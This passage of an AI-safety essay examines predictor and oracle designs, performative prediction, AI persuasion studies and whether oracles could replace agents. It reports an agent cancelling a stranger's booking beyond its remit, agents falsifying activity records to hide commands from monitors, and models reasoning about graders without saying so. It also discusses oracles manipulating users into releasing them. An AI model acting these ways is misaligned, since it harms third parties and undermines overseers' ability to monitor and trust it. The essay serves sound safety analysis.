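Small risks can also add up. If each answer can raise the log-odds of a harm by up to 0.05, and the effects simply add, 100 answers could raise the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 150. Bengio and colleagues therefore also need to assume that even the ideal reasoner's answers, after passing the guardrail, stay within the limit for total risk. Builders of a real system would have to check this for each use.

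Mistakes in contextualization could matter more than noise usually does. Suppose the labelling program, which nobody has built yet, regularly labels one manufacturer's claimed test results as direct measurements. A Predictor that reports what the program would accept as true then scores better than one that reports what is true. The Predictor doesn't need a goal for this to happen, but its answers will be wrong in just those cases where people most need an independent opinion.

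### Beliefs that stay hidden

A similar problem arises whenever people try to train a system to report what it has worked out. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict the picture correctly, the AI may have to represent the theft somewhere in its network.

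The owner asks whether the diamond is still there. To train the AI to answer such questions, people give it examples in which they think they know the truth. The AI can do well on these examples by reporting what is in the vault, or by reporting what a person watching the camera feed would believe. Both methods give the same answers when people are right. When the feed is misleading, people's labels are wrong, and the second method scores better. The AI might then say that the diamond is safe while representing its theft internally.

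Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid part of this problem by not treating what people say as the truth. The probabilities that the Predictor gives to the Explainer's statements must also fit together. Suppose the Predictor says that a software patch has a 30% chance of containing a backdoor, a hidden way for attackers to get in, and that a patch with a backdoor has a 5% chance of being safe. The chance that the patch is safe is then at most

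$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.715$$

If the Predictor also assigns a 90% probability to the patch being safe, its estimates are inconsistent, and training will penalise it. But if it assigns a 5% probability to a backdoor, the limit on the probability that the patch is safe rises to 95%, and the same false 90% estimate becomes consistent. Consistency checks catch a false estimate only when it contradicts the Predictor's other estimates.

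A Predictor might also represent something it cannot express in sentences. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but they argue that a hidden goal would be dangerous only if it produced a coordinated pattern of errors about harm, which is unlikely under the theorem. The argument about hidden beliefs therefore depends on $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ being small.

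Existing language models represent things that they leave out of their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor that Anthropic used on the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. It detected signs that the model was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

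Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, so a Predictor might not develop the same habit. Still, the results show that hidden representations can affect behaviour and that researchers can find at least some of them. Builders of a Predictor could use the same tools instead of relying only on its explanations.

### How to test the approach

Wrong answers alone would not show that a Predictor has a goal. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Training on many such tests could teach it to state guesses as facts, even if it has no goal involving what people do with them. The Predictor's training should instead reward it for reporting a 20% probability, so frequent confident guesses would show that this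 part of the method had failed.

A test for goals has to check whether answers change when only their consequences change. Researchers could adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used. They would train one copy of a Predictor on documents in which high forecasts lead its operators to give it more computing power, and another on documents in which low forecasts do. Both copies would then forecast events that no forecast could influence, such as whether a sealed coin toss came up heads. If $Q_{\text{high}}$ and $Q_{\text{low}}$ are their average answers, the measure of steering is

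$$G = Q_{\text{high}} - Q_{\text{low}}$$

An honest Predictor should have a $G$ of about zero, while one that tries to gain computing power should have a positive $G$. To find the cause, researchers could train three systems from scratch on the same material: a Scientist AI Predictor, an ordinary language model trained by imitation, and a Predictor that is also rewarded for the effects of its answers. The results would support the remedy if the other two systems steered and the Scientist AI Predictor did not. If the Scientist AI Predictor steered as much as the others, removing the reward would not have been enough.

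The researchers would need to repeat the training many times with different random starting values, because the theorem is about how often training goes wrong. If none of $n$ runs produces a dangerous Predictor, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. A thousand clean runs would rule out a rate above about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

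Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors among those with nearly the same loss. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not prove it. They also suggest testing whether anything the training process responds to, such as the size of its updates, indicates which of these Predictors are dangerous. If something does, training could favour the dangerous ones by accident, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ might be large.

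Predictors small enough to train a thousand times may be too weak to plan or to steer anyone, so a $G$ near zero in them would be only mildly encouraging. The researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment at several sizes and see whether $G$ grows as the forecasts get better. If $G$ stayed near zero in Predictors that could forecast human plans as well as the best language models do, that would be much better evidence than anyone has now.

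## Whether an answer can inform people without steering them

Even a Predictor with no goals would change the world, because people ask it questions in order to act on the answers. Often their actions don't affect the thing predicted. For example, people carry umbrellas when rain is forecast, but this doesn't affect whether it rains. A prediction that does change the event it is about, once people act on it, is called a performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a navigation service that forecasts light traffic on a road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it up.

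### A forecast that makes itself true

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. The chance of success becomes 0.1 if the oracle announces 0.1, and 0.9 if it announces 0.9. An announcement of 0.8 would also come true, but only precariously.

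Let $g(p)$ be the chance of success after the oracle announces $p$. A prediction is self-consistent if it is still right once people have read it:

$$g(p) = p$$

With the formula Heitzig uses for $g$, announcing a chance of 0.4 would be wrong because the announcement would lower the chance to 0.31. Correcting the answer to 0.31 would lower the chance to 0.23, and further corrections would lead down to 0.1. Corrections that started slightly above 0.8 would lead up to 0.9.

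Honesty rules out 0.4 but doesn't settle the choice between 0.1 and 0.9. Rewarding accuracy doesn't settle it either, because both answers earn an average reward of 0.91 under the quadratic rule that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered. The rule disfavours 0.8, which earns 0.84 on average, only because the startup's fate would be harder to predict after that answer.

Suppose the oracle answers the same question for 1,000 such startups. If it always announces 0.9, about 900 succeed. If it always announces 0.1, about 100 do. Its forecasts match the results either way, so checking its record would reveal no fault. By choosing which answer to give, the oracle can change the outcome for about 800 companies without ever giving a false answer. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this freedom for its own ends, such as making the world easier to predict.

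Past data would not reveal that a forecast of 0.9 could also be accurate. While the oracle announces a 0.1 chance of success, nine in ten startups fail, so a forecast of 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.73. Once the oracle announces 0.9, that error drops to 0.09 because the announcement changes how many startups succeed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of improvement "steering", as opposed to "learning", which means fitting the world as it already is.

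### Can a public forecast be right at all?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 by distinguishing private predictions, which do not affect the outcome, from public ones. That same year, Herbert Simon studied the problem in elections, where a published forecast may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog.

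They showed that at least one self-consistent forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. A probability can't be below 0 or above 1, so $g(p) - p$ is at least zero when $p = 0$ and at most zero when $p = 1$. Because $g(p) - p$ is continuous, it must equal zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1, which means $g(p) = p$.

There is often only one such point. This is the case if raising the forecast by one percentage point always raises the chance of the event by less than one point, or lowers it, as with the traffic forecast. Several answers can come true only if, over some range, raising the forecast by one point raises the chance by more than one point. In the startup example this happens around 0.8, where an extra point in the announcement adds about 1.17 points to the chance of success. The problem is therefore most serious in cases like bank runs and fundraising, where people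 act on what they expect others to do.

If a small change in an answer can abruptly change what people do, there may be no answer that stays accurate once they act on it. Suppose a city closes a bridge whenever the forecast chance of its collapsing under traffic is at least 50%. The chance is 90% if the bridge stays open and zero if it closes. Any forecast below 50% is too low because the city leaves the bridge open, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high because the city closes it.

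*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can always efficiently find forecasts that are right on average, even in cases like this. But Perdomo warns that such forecasts are often undesirable. With many bridges like this one, a forecaster could announce a 49% chance of collapse for 55% of them and a 51% chance for the rest. About half the bridges would then collapse under traffic, matching the average forecast.

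### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove any reward the oracle could get from people's reactions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle could give an answer that persuades its users to release it, and would earn its highest possible reward by getting out.

Their counterfactual oracle works as follows. Someone asks for a quantity $F$, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle records its answer $o$. A random device then decides whether to hide the answer. Usually it doesn't, and the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads $o$. Occasionally, perhaps for one question in a hundred, the device hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the true value and scores the oracle on its accuracy. If $I_E$ is 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 when it isn't,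 the reward is

$$R = I_E \times S(F, o), \qquad \text{for example with } S(F,o) = -(F-o)^2$$

Only hidden answers affect the reward, so the oracle does best by giving the average value that $F$ would have if nobody read the answer. Manipulating readers cannot increase its reward, because the oracle has already received a reward of zero and stopped before anyone reads an answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 got a forecast of 6, and earned $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$ when people saw it. The self-consistent forecast for this company would have been 10.5, since $4.2 + 0.6 \times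 10.5 = 10.5$.

Heitzig objects that such an answer predicts what would happen if nobody read it, but its readers are not in that situation. In his startup example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the founder gets no answer, but 0.31 if the founder reads "0.4".

This objection is strong for startups and share prices but weak for warnings, because people who want to prevent a danger often need to know what would happen if nobody knew about it. If a counterfactual oracle gave a 90% chance that the bridge would collapse, the city would close it, and nobody would mind that the forecast didn't come true.

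The design also has practical drawbacks. The city would get no warning for one bridge in a hundred. It couldn't ask a second oracle either, because the first might then predict a world where people read the second one's answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone would test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. The automated scoring system has to be safe from tampering, since it is the only source of reward.

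### Choosing from a short list

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people read every answer the oracle gives, but it can only pick from a list they wrote in advance. If the list has $N$ answers, its choice carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

Suppose the list names 26 companies and the question is which one's shares will do best next week. The answer carries at most 4.7 bits. After the week is over, the oracle earns

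$$R = \frac{N - r}{N - 1}$$

where $r$ is the rank of the company it picked. The best performer earns it 1, the sixth best 0.8 and the worst 0. At about five bits per English word, a 300-word reply carries some 1,500 bits, which is plenty for a threat or a plea for release. Nobody would put either on the list.

Long answers are hard to assemble safely from short ones. Suppose people are confident that no five-bit message is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. But if nobody can check one half without the other, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to verify each part, and settle the reward for it, before asking for the next. The search for one molecule among a trillion with 40 yes-or-no questions would not meet this requirement, because nobody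 can verify that the molecule is in the first half of the list until they have found it.

The obvious drawback is that the oracle can't suggest anything its users haven't thought of. It could pick the most promising of 32 known drugs but not describe a new one.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers also does little to prevent performative prediction, since choosing between forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 for the startup takes only one bit. If the oracle names a company's shares as next week's best, investors may buy them, and the oracle then earns a reward for a result it caused. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely. Low bandwidth is a defence against manipulative messages, but people still have to choose their questions carefully.

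### Reporting a range

Heitzig accepts that answers influence people, since that is why they ask, and tries to remove the oracle's choice instead. His oracle reports a set of probabilities. Readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, and the chance that results must still be in the set. The set must also contain nothing that no such reading would bring about. If $f(C)$ is the chance of the event when readers act on the set $C$, the condition is

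$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}$$

The part $C'$ can be empty, which represents getting no answer, so the set always includes the baseline chance without an answer. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists. A fixed rule requires the oracle to report that set, so it cannot choose among answers.

The answer is easy to compute if it has to be an interval and people react in a regular way. Suppose the baseline is 0.3, and announcing $p$ makes the chance

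$$g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$$

If announcing a probability $p$ makes the chance of an event $0.3 + 0.5p$, announcing 0.3 would make the chance 0.45. Announcing 0.45 would make it 0.525, and repeating this would bring it closer and closer to 0.6. A forecast of 0.6 would be correct once announced, because $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. The oracle reports "0.3 to 0.6". The interval has to reach 0.6 because if it ended at 0.5, for example, a reader who acted on 0.5 would make the chance 0.55, which is outside the interval.

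Heitzig's proof of this shortcut requires $g$ to be continuous and never to fall as $p$ rises, which is true of this straight line. It also requires the chance that results from announcing a range to lie between the lowest and highest chances that would result from announcing single numbers in that range. We can't check this from the formula for $g$, which covers only single numbers. The condition holds if readers act on the midpoint, 0.45, which makes the chance 0.525. It fails if a vague answer scares investors off and the chance drops to 0.2.

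The condition fails in Heitzig's startup example, where he assumes that a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the chance towards 0.4. The smallest set there consists of everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.4. It leaves out 0.9 because repeated corrections from the baseline lead down to 0.1. Heitzig also offers a version that treats all the self-consistent answers alike, which gives 0.10 to 0.90. An investor who would invest at any chance above 50% learns almost nothing from that range.

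Heitzig's rule gives up some precision, because the interval can be wide even when the oracle has only one self-consistent answer available. In the example with the straight line, that answer is 0.6, and an oracle that gave it would have been exactly right without exercising any discretion.

A small error in the baseline can also matter a great deal. Take the startup formula again, but suppose readers act on the midpoint of a range, so that the shortcut applies. With a baseline of 0.79, the oracle reports 0.1 to 0.79, and with a baseline of 0.81, it reports 0.81 to 0.9. The rule gives the oracle no choice of answer, but the estimates it uses could still change the result. Those estimates are hard to check because only the answer the oracle actually gives can be compared with an outcome. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

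### Leaving the choice to written rules

Bengio and colleagues divide the problem between the Predictor and the program code around it. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor estimates what would happen if the system announced a probability of 0.1, 0.9, and so on, and each of these is an ordinary question with one best answer. The code then looks for announcements that would be accurate once made. If there are several, it chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm.

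The system still steers people, but by a rule they can read and dispute. For the startup, the code will announce 0.9 if the rule counts a failed company as the harm, but it might announce 0.1 if the rule counts large losses for investors. Whoever writes the rule has the power that would otherwise be hidden in the network, which could be a lot if the oracle is widely used. Heitzig suggests his smallest set as one possible rule because it favours neither high nor low probabilities, although the code is meant to release a single answer, not a set.

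When no announcement would come true, Bengio and colleagues allow the code to release one that comes close. Used alone, this rule would leave the bridge open despite the danger. Announcing 49% keeps the bridge open and misses the resulting chance of 90% by 41 points, while announcing 50% closes it and misses the resulting chance of zero by 50 points. The code would therefore announce 49%. A rule that put predicted harm first would avoid this outcome.

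The city could do better by asking how likely a collapse is if the bridge stays open and how likely it is if the bridge closes. The answers, 90% and zero, remain true whatever the city decides. This works when the people asking control what the outcome depends on. A founder can ask about her chances with and without another million dollars, but she can't ask separately about every way hundreds of investors might react to the forecast and to one another.

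### How far AI answers shift people's views

Most people who consult AI get answers in prose, which leaves much more room for influence than a single number. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured that influence in experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and different instructions increased it by up to 27%. Telling a model to provide many facts worked best, shifting views by nearly 11 percentage points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Professional video advertisements typically shift views by about 4.5 points. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the model most heavily optimised for persuasion moved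 opponents of a position by 25 points.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model under pressure to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts to invent them. The finding gives some support to Bengio's view that developers who want an honest model shouldn't reward it for its effect on people.

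Views about well-known politicians seem harder to move. In an experiment described by Scientific American, more than 2,000 American adults talked to an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and their preferences shifted by only a couple of points. That may still be more than campaigns usually achieve. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

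AI now also persuades better than experts, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had researched the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, but the AI shifted views 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

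The researchers then made the AI write about 51 words per message at human speed, instead of nearly 300 words almost instantly. With these limits, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had been practising against it. This supports limiting an oracle's output, but the limit has to be much tighter, because those debaters still shifted views by 9.7 points and a 51-word message carries about 255 bits, about fifty times as many as a choice from 32 answers.

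In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade people. The results therefore show what a misaligned oracle might be able to do, but they overstate the effect of one that only answers questions.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied advice without such an instruction. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. Participants found the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but it didn't detectably change how much they gave. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to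 rule out an effect of several pounds.

People seem to have influenced the AI more than it influenced them. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers. It endorsed what people were inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. An adviser like this steers people very little, but it doesn't inform them very well either.

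When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed an AI to raise money for Save the Children, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers. The two experiments differ in many ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people's trust in an AI matters less than whether the AI is trying to change what they do.

Reliance may also build up with use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It reports that emotional support from AI changed people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen to receive it.

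Answers can also affect people who never read them. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment in which randomly selected patients were given access to a chatbot. Their doctors then prescribed fewer of the drugs that are often overprescribed and ordered more diagnostic tests. That may well have been better medicine, although the patients were less satisfied with their consultations and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. A chatbot with no goals could have had the same effect, because the doctors were responding to what their patients now knew and asked for.

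## Whether people would use an oracle in place of agents

Suppose developers built an oracle that was accurate, had no goals and didn't steer the people who consulted it. It would reduce the danger from agents only if people used it for work they would otherwise have given to agents. If they used both, the agents would be as hard to control as before.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tool AIs because users get more value from them and because the freedom to act makes a system better even at answering questions.

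Most people want results more than advice. A driver looks up a route to get somewhere, so a self-driving car is worth more than good directions. Waiting for a person to act on each answer also takes time, which is a serious handicap in work like high-speed trading. People don't always improve the result, either. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first chose most of the moves and later picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

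YouTube replaced a working predictor with a system that steers viewers, which was worth more to the company. Its recommendation system used to predict which video a viewer would watch next. Engineers then used reinforcement learning to make it account for the later effects of its recommendations. One of them said in 2019 that this was YouTube's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years, because the system could "lead the users toward a different state".

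The argument about intelligence starts from some data being much more informative than others. Suppose researchers want the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a drug works, and every higher dose works too. If other people choose the doses to test at random, a system needs roughly 1,000 results to locate the threshold. If it chooses each dose itself, it can halve the range every time and needs only 10, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. In general, reducing the error to a fraction $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ random examples but only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ well-chosen ones. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting moves in records of human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions the records didn't contain.

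Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. This is true, but it doesn't show how much better the agent would be. Many of the actions he lists also happen inside the computer, such as concentrating on one part of an image or spending longer on a hard question. A Predictor could do these things without having a goal in the outside world. The Explainer in Scientist AI already chooses which hypotheses to consider, and people could run the most informative experiments for it. Waiting a day for someone to approve an experiment matters little when a drug trial takes a year, but it would severely slow a programmer whose tests each take a second.

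Commercial pressure can also turn a tool into an agent without anyone deciding to build one. Holden Karnofsky gave Google Maps as an example of a tool, which has no goal that tricking a driver would serve. Branwen replies that Google almost certainly tests versions of the service on its users and keeps the ones that increase use. The routes the service suggests also change the traffic, which becomes data for the next version. He thinks Google Maps may therefore have become an agent with a hidden goal. Consequence-invariant training would rule out choosing versions this way, but a company that used it would have to ignore what its customers liked.

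### From an answer to an action

Even if the oracle never changes, its users can act on what it tells them. They can ask for a plan and follow it without understanding it, or ask for a program and run it, and the program may be an agent. An early experiment of this kind apparently came only a few weeks after OpenAI let outside programmers use its GPT-3 model in June 2020, when somebody connected the model to a computer's command line and tried to make it work by itself.

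A Predictor would be especially easy to convert. A short program could list possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely the user's goal is after each one, and carry out the action with the highest probability:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, Q(\text{goal} \mid a)$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's answer. The Predictor still has no goal, but the whole system pursues whatever goal the user typed in. If a hospital manager typed "as few names on the waiting list as possible", the program could arrive at the plan of removing patients who miss a phone call, even though every prediction it used was honest. Bengio and colleagues want any such program to be code that people can inspect, with a guardrail around it. Someone who copied the Predictor could leave the guardrail out.

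An honest oracle might even recommend that people turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that looks for the best plan within its controller's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which is probably the most effective of them, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. At the hospital, a Predictor might give a 40% chance of getting the waiting list below 200 names by spring if the staff carry out a plan, and an 85% chance if an agent does. Both numbers could be correct, and the Predictor would have no preference between the options, but the manager would still have a good reason to choose the agent.

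### What agents are worth now

Agents are now the main product of the leading AI laboratories. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies build agents because users want them and building them makes business sense. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reflects what customers pay for. It says the models helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours.

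The Remote Labor Index measures how much paid work agents can do from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and 3D modelling. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

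That increase could determine whether using an agent saves money. The projects were worth a little over \$144,000 in total, or about \$600 each, and the July test allowed Fable 5 to spend up to \$150 on each one. Suppose a client tries the agent first on every project and hires a person whenever it fails. On average, the client would avoid paying a person \$97 per project at a 16.1% success rate and \$248 at 41.3%. If the agent spent the full \$150 each time, the client would lose \$53 per project at the lower rate and gain \$98 at the higher one, before paying anyone to check the work.

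Agents are still poor substitutes for whole employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. But a company can still profit from an agent by giving it only the tasks it does well.

### How much prediction alone could do

AI prediction has improved just as much. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with people on questions about future events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the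 Metaculus Cup in September, which no AI had won before.

For some decisions, a good forecast provides nearly all the value. Suppose a surge of patients costs a hospital \$40,000 in one week out of five, and extra nurses, who cost \$10,000 a week, prevent the loss. Without a forecast, the hospital does best by never hiring them, and loses \$8,000 a week on average. If a forecast catches 80% of the surges and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other weeks, the average cost is

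$$0.2\,(0.8 \times 10{,}000 + 0.2 \times 40{,}000) + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}000$$

dollars a week. The forecast halves the cost, and an agent that also telephoned the nurses would save only a few minutes more.

The projects in the Remote Labor Index are very different. A client who wants an animated film gets almost no value from a forecast of whether a film would be good, because somebody still has to make it. An oracle that could return files as well as text might supply the film as an answer, but agents do such work by repeatedly using software to open the file, look at it and correct what is wrong. Prediction can provide most of the value when people make a few important decisions that are easy to carry out, but agents have the advantage when most of the work is in carrying decisions out, as in much of programming, design and administration.

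Medical research lies between the two. A correct prediction that a molecule will work could save years of failed trials, so an oracle might be very valuable even if it did only a small share of laboratory tasks. The Metaculus results don't show whether a Predictor would be good enough for this, because the winning bots are ordinary AI systems, which typically search for news and choose what to read before they answer. Nobody has yet trained a full Predictor, so customers have never been able to choose between one and an agent.

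### Using a Predictor to check an agent

If customers insist on agents, they could still use a Predictor as a guardrail. *AI Safety* describes an incident that a guardrail might have prevented. An Australian asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the first person on the list, which moved its user up to third. He had not asked for this and told the agent to undo it, but it couldn't restore the other person's place.

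With a guardrail, the agent would have had to submit the cancellation as a proposal. The software that controls its access to tools would hold the request and give the Predictor the facts: what the command does, whose booking it affects, and that the user has no authority over it. The Predictor might estimate a 95% chance that the user moves up and a 97% chance that another customer loses a place without agreeing to it. If the agent did nothing, the chance of that harm might be 1%. The proposal would then raise the log-odds of harm by

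$$\ln\frac{0.97}{0.03} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 8.1$$

which is far above a threshold of 0.69, the level that would allow the odds to double. The software would block the request, and could ask the agent for another plan or refer the matter to a person. If the agent then proposed asking the gym to send an alert when a place came free, the predicted harm would hardly change and the request would go through.

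The check works only if the Predictor sees what the agent is actually going to do. In a 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tested this on a small scale. *AI Safety* recommends a separate monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, so the agent can't alter the monitor's records.

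### Would a good checker make the agent redundant?

A Predictor that could judge everything an agent does would have to be about as capable as the agent. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent when the trusted system has similar abilities and probably costs about as much to run. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some possible AI models no efficient external filter can reliably block harmful prompts or outputs.

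One reply is that checking work is often easier than doing it. The Predictor could have seen that cancelling a stranger's reservation was wrong without knowing how to find weaknesses in booking systems. But checking isn't easier for all work. When the Center for AI Safety tested AI judges on the Remote Labor Index, the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold, 新智元 reports. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model. A reviewer could detect this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape, so an AI that can't use the professional software can't check such work properly.

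A better reply is that an agent can narrow down the options with less computation, which makes it useful even if the Predictor could in principle replace it. Suppose a job takes 500 steps, with 50 plausible actions at each step. Using the Predictor to choose every action would take 25,000 predictions. If an ordinary agent proposes one action at a time, the Predictor has to assess only 500 actions. The saving would shrink if the guardrail rejected many proposals, and an untrustworthy agent might propose actions whose harm is especially hard to see.

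Two equally capable systems can also do better than one. In the July test, a separate agent reviewed Fable 5's work by opening the finished files, comparing them with the client's instructions and sending them back for correction. The Center for AI Safety thought this helped turn extra spending into better work. The reviewer was presumably no more capable than Fable 5, which was the strongest model in the test, but it was looking for mistakes that Fable 5 had no reason to hide.

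If a Predictor became good and cheap enough to run everything, Ball and colleagues would be right that the untrusted agent was unnecessary. Companies could replace the agent with a simple program that was built around the Predictor and had goals people could read. Supporters of Scientist AI would welcome this, and a guardrail would have been a step towards it.

It is less certain whether customers would pay for a guardrail. In the gym incident, a stranger lost a place and the user gained from it. This user objected, but many others might not have noticed or cared. Customers have good reason to pay for protection against an agent that deletes their own files, but much less reason to pay to protect other people.

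### Who controls the oracle

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2012 that a safe oracle would give its owners immense power and that rivals racing to build one would be tempted to cut corners. The precautions they discussed, such as erasing the oracle's work after each exchange and restricting its answers, all make it slower or less useful. A competitor who skipped them would get more out of the same technology, and could gain still more by letting the system act.

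Even a small advantage in prediction can be very profitable. Someone who is right about 55% of even-money bets, and stakes a tenth of their money each time, can expect their wealth to grow at an average logarithmic rate of

$$0.55\ln(1.1) + 0.45\ln(0.9) \approx 0.005$$

per bet. After 1,000 bets, it would typically have grown about 150-fold. In practice, other people would stop accepting the bets or prices would adjust long before then. But a government could use the same advantage in negotiations or war, where its opponents might have no way to stop playing.

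Branwen's essay quotes Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* that an oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, and that the operator might not be legitimate or use it for the common good. Bostrom thought the rules for which questions people may ask, in what order, and who sees the answers could matter a great deal. An oracle might also refuse any question if it predicts that answering would lead to a catastrophe. The guardrail in Scientist AI could do this, but its owners would decide what counts as a catastrophe and could switch the rule off for themselves. Making an oracle honest might even worsen the political problem of who controls it, since an honest oracle would be more useful to a dictator than one that might mislead him.

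People could also lose control of an oracle by relying on it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy or society that nobody dares to turn it off, whatever it does. A hospital that had used one for twenty years might no longer employ anyone who could allocate beds without it. Wide use of oracles would displace some agents, but it would also make people less able to turn the oracles off, which was supposed to keep them safe.

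### Favouring non-agentic AI by law

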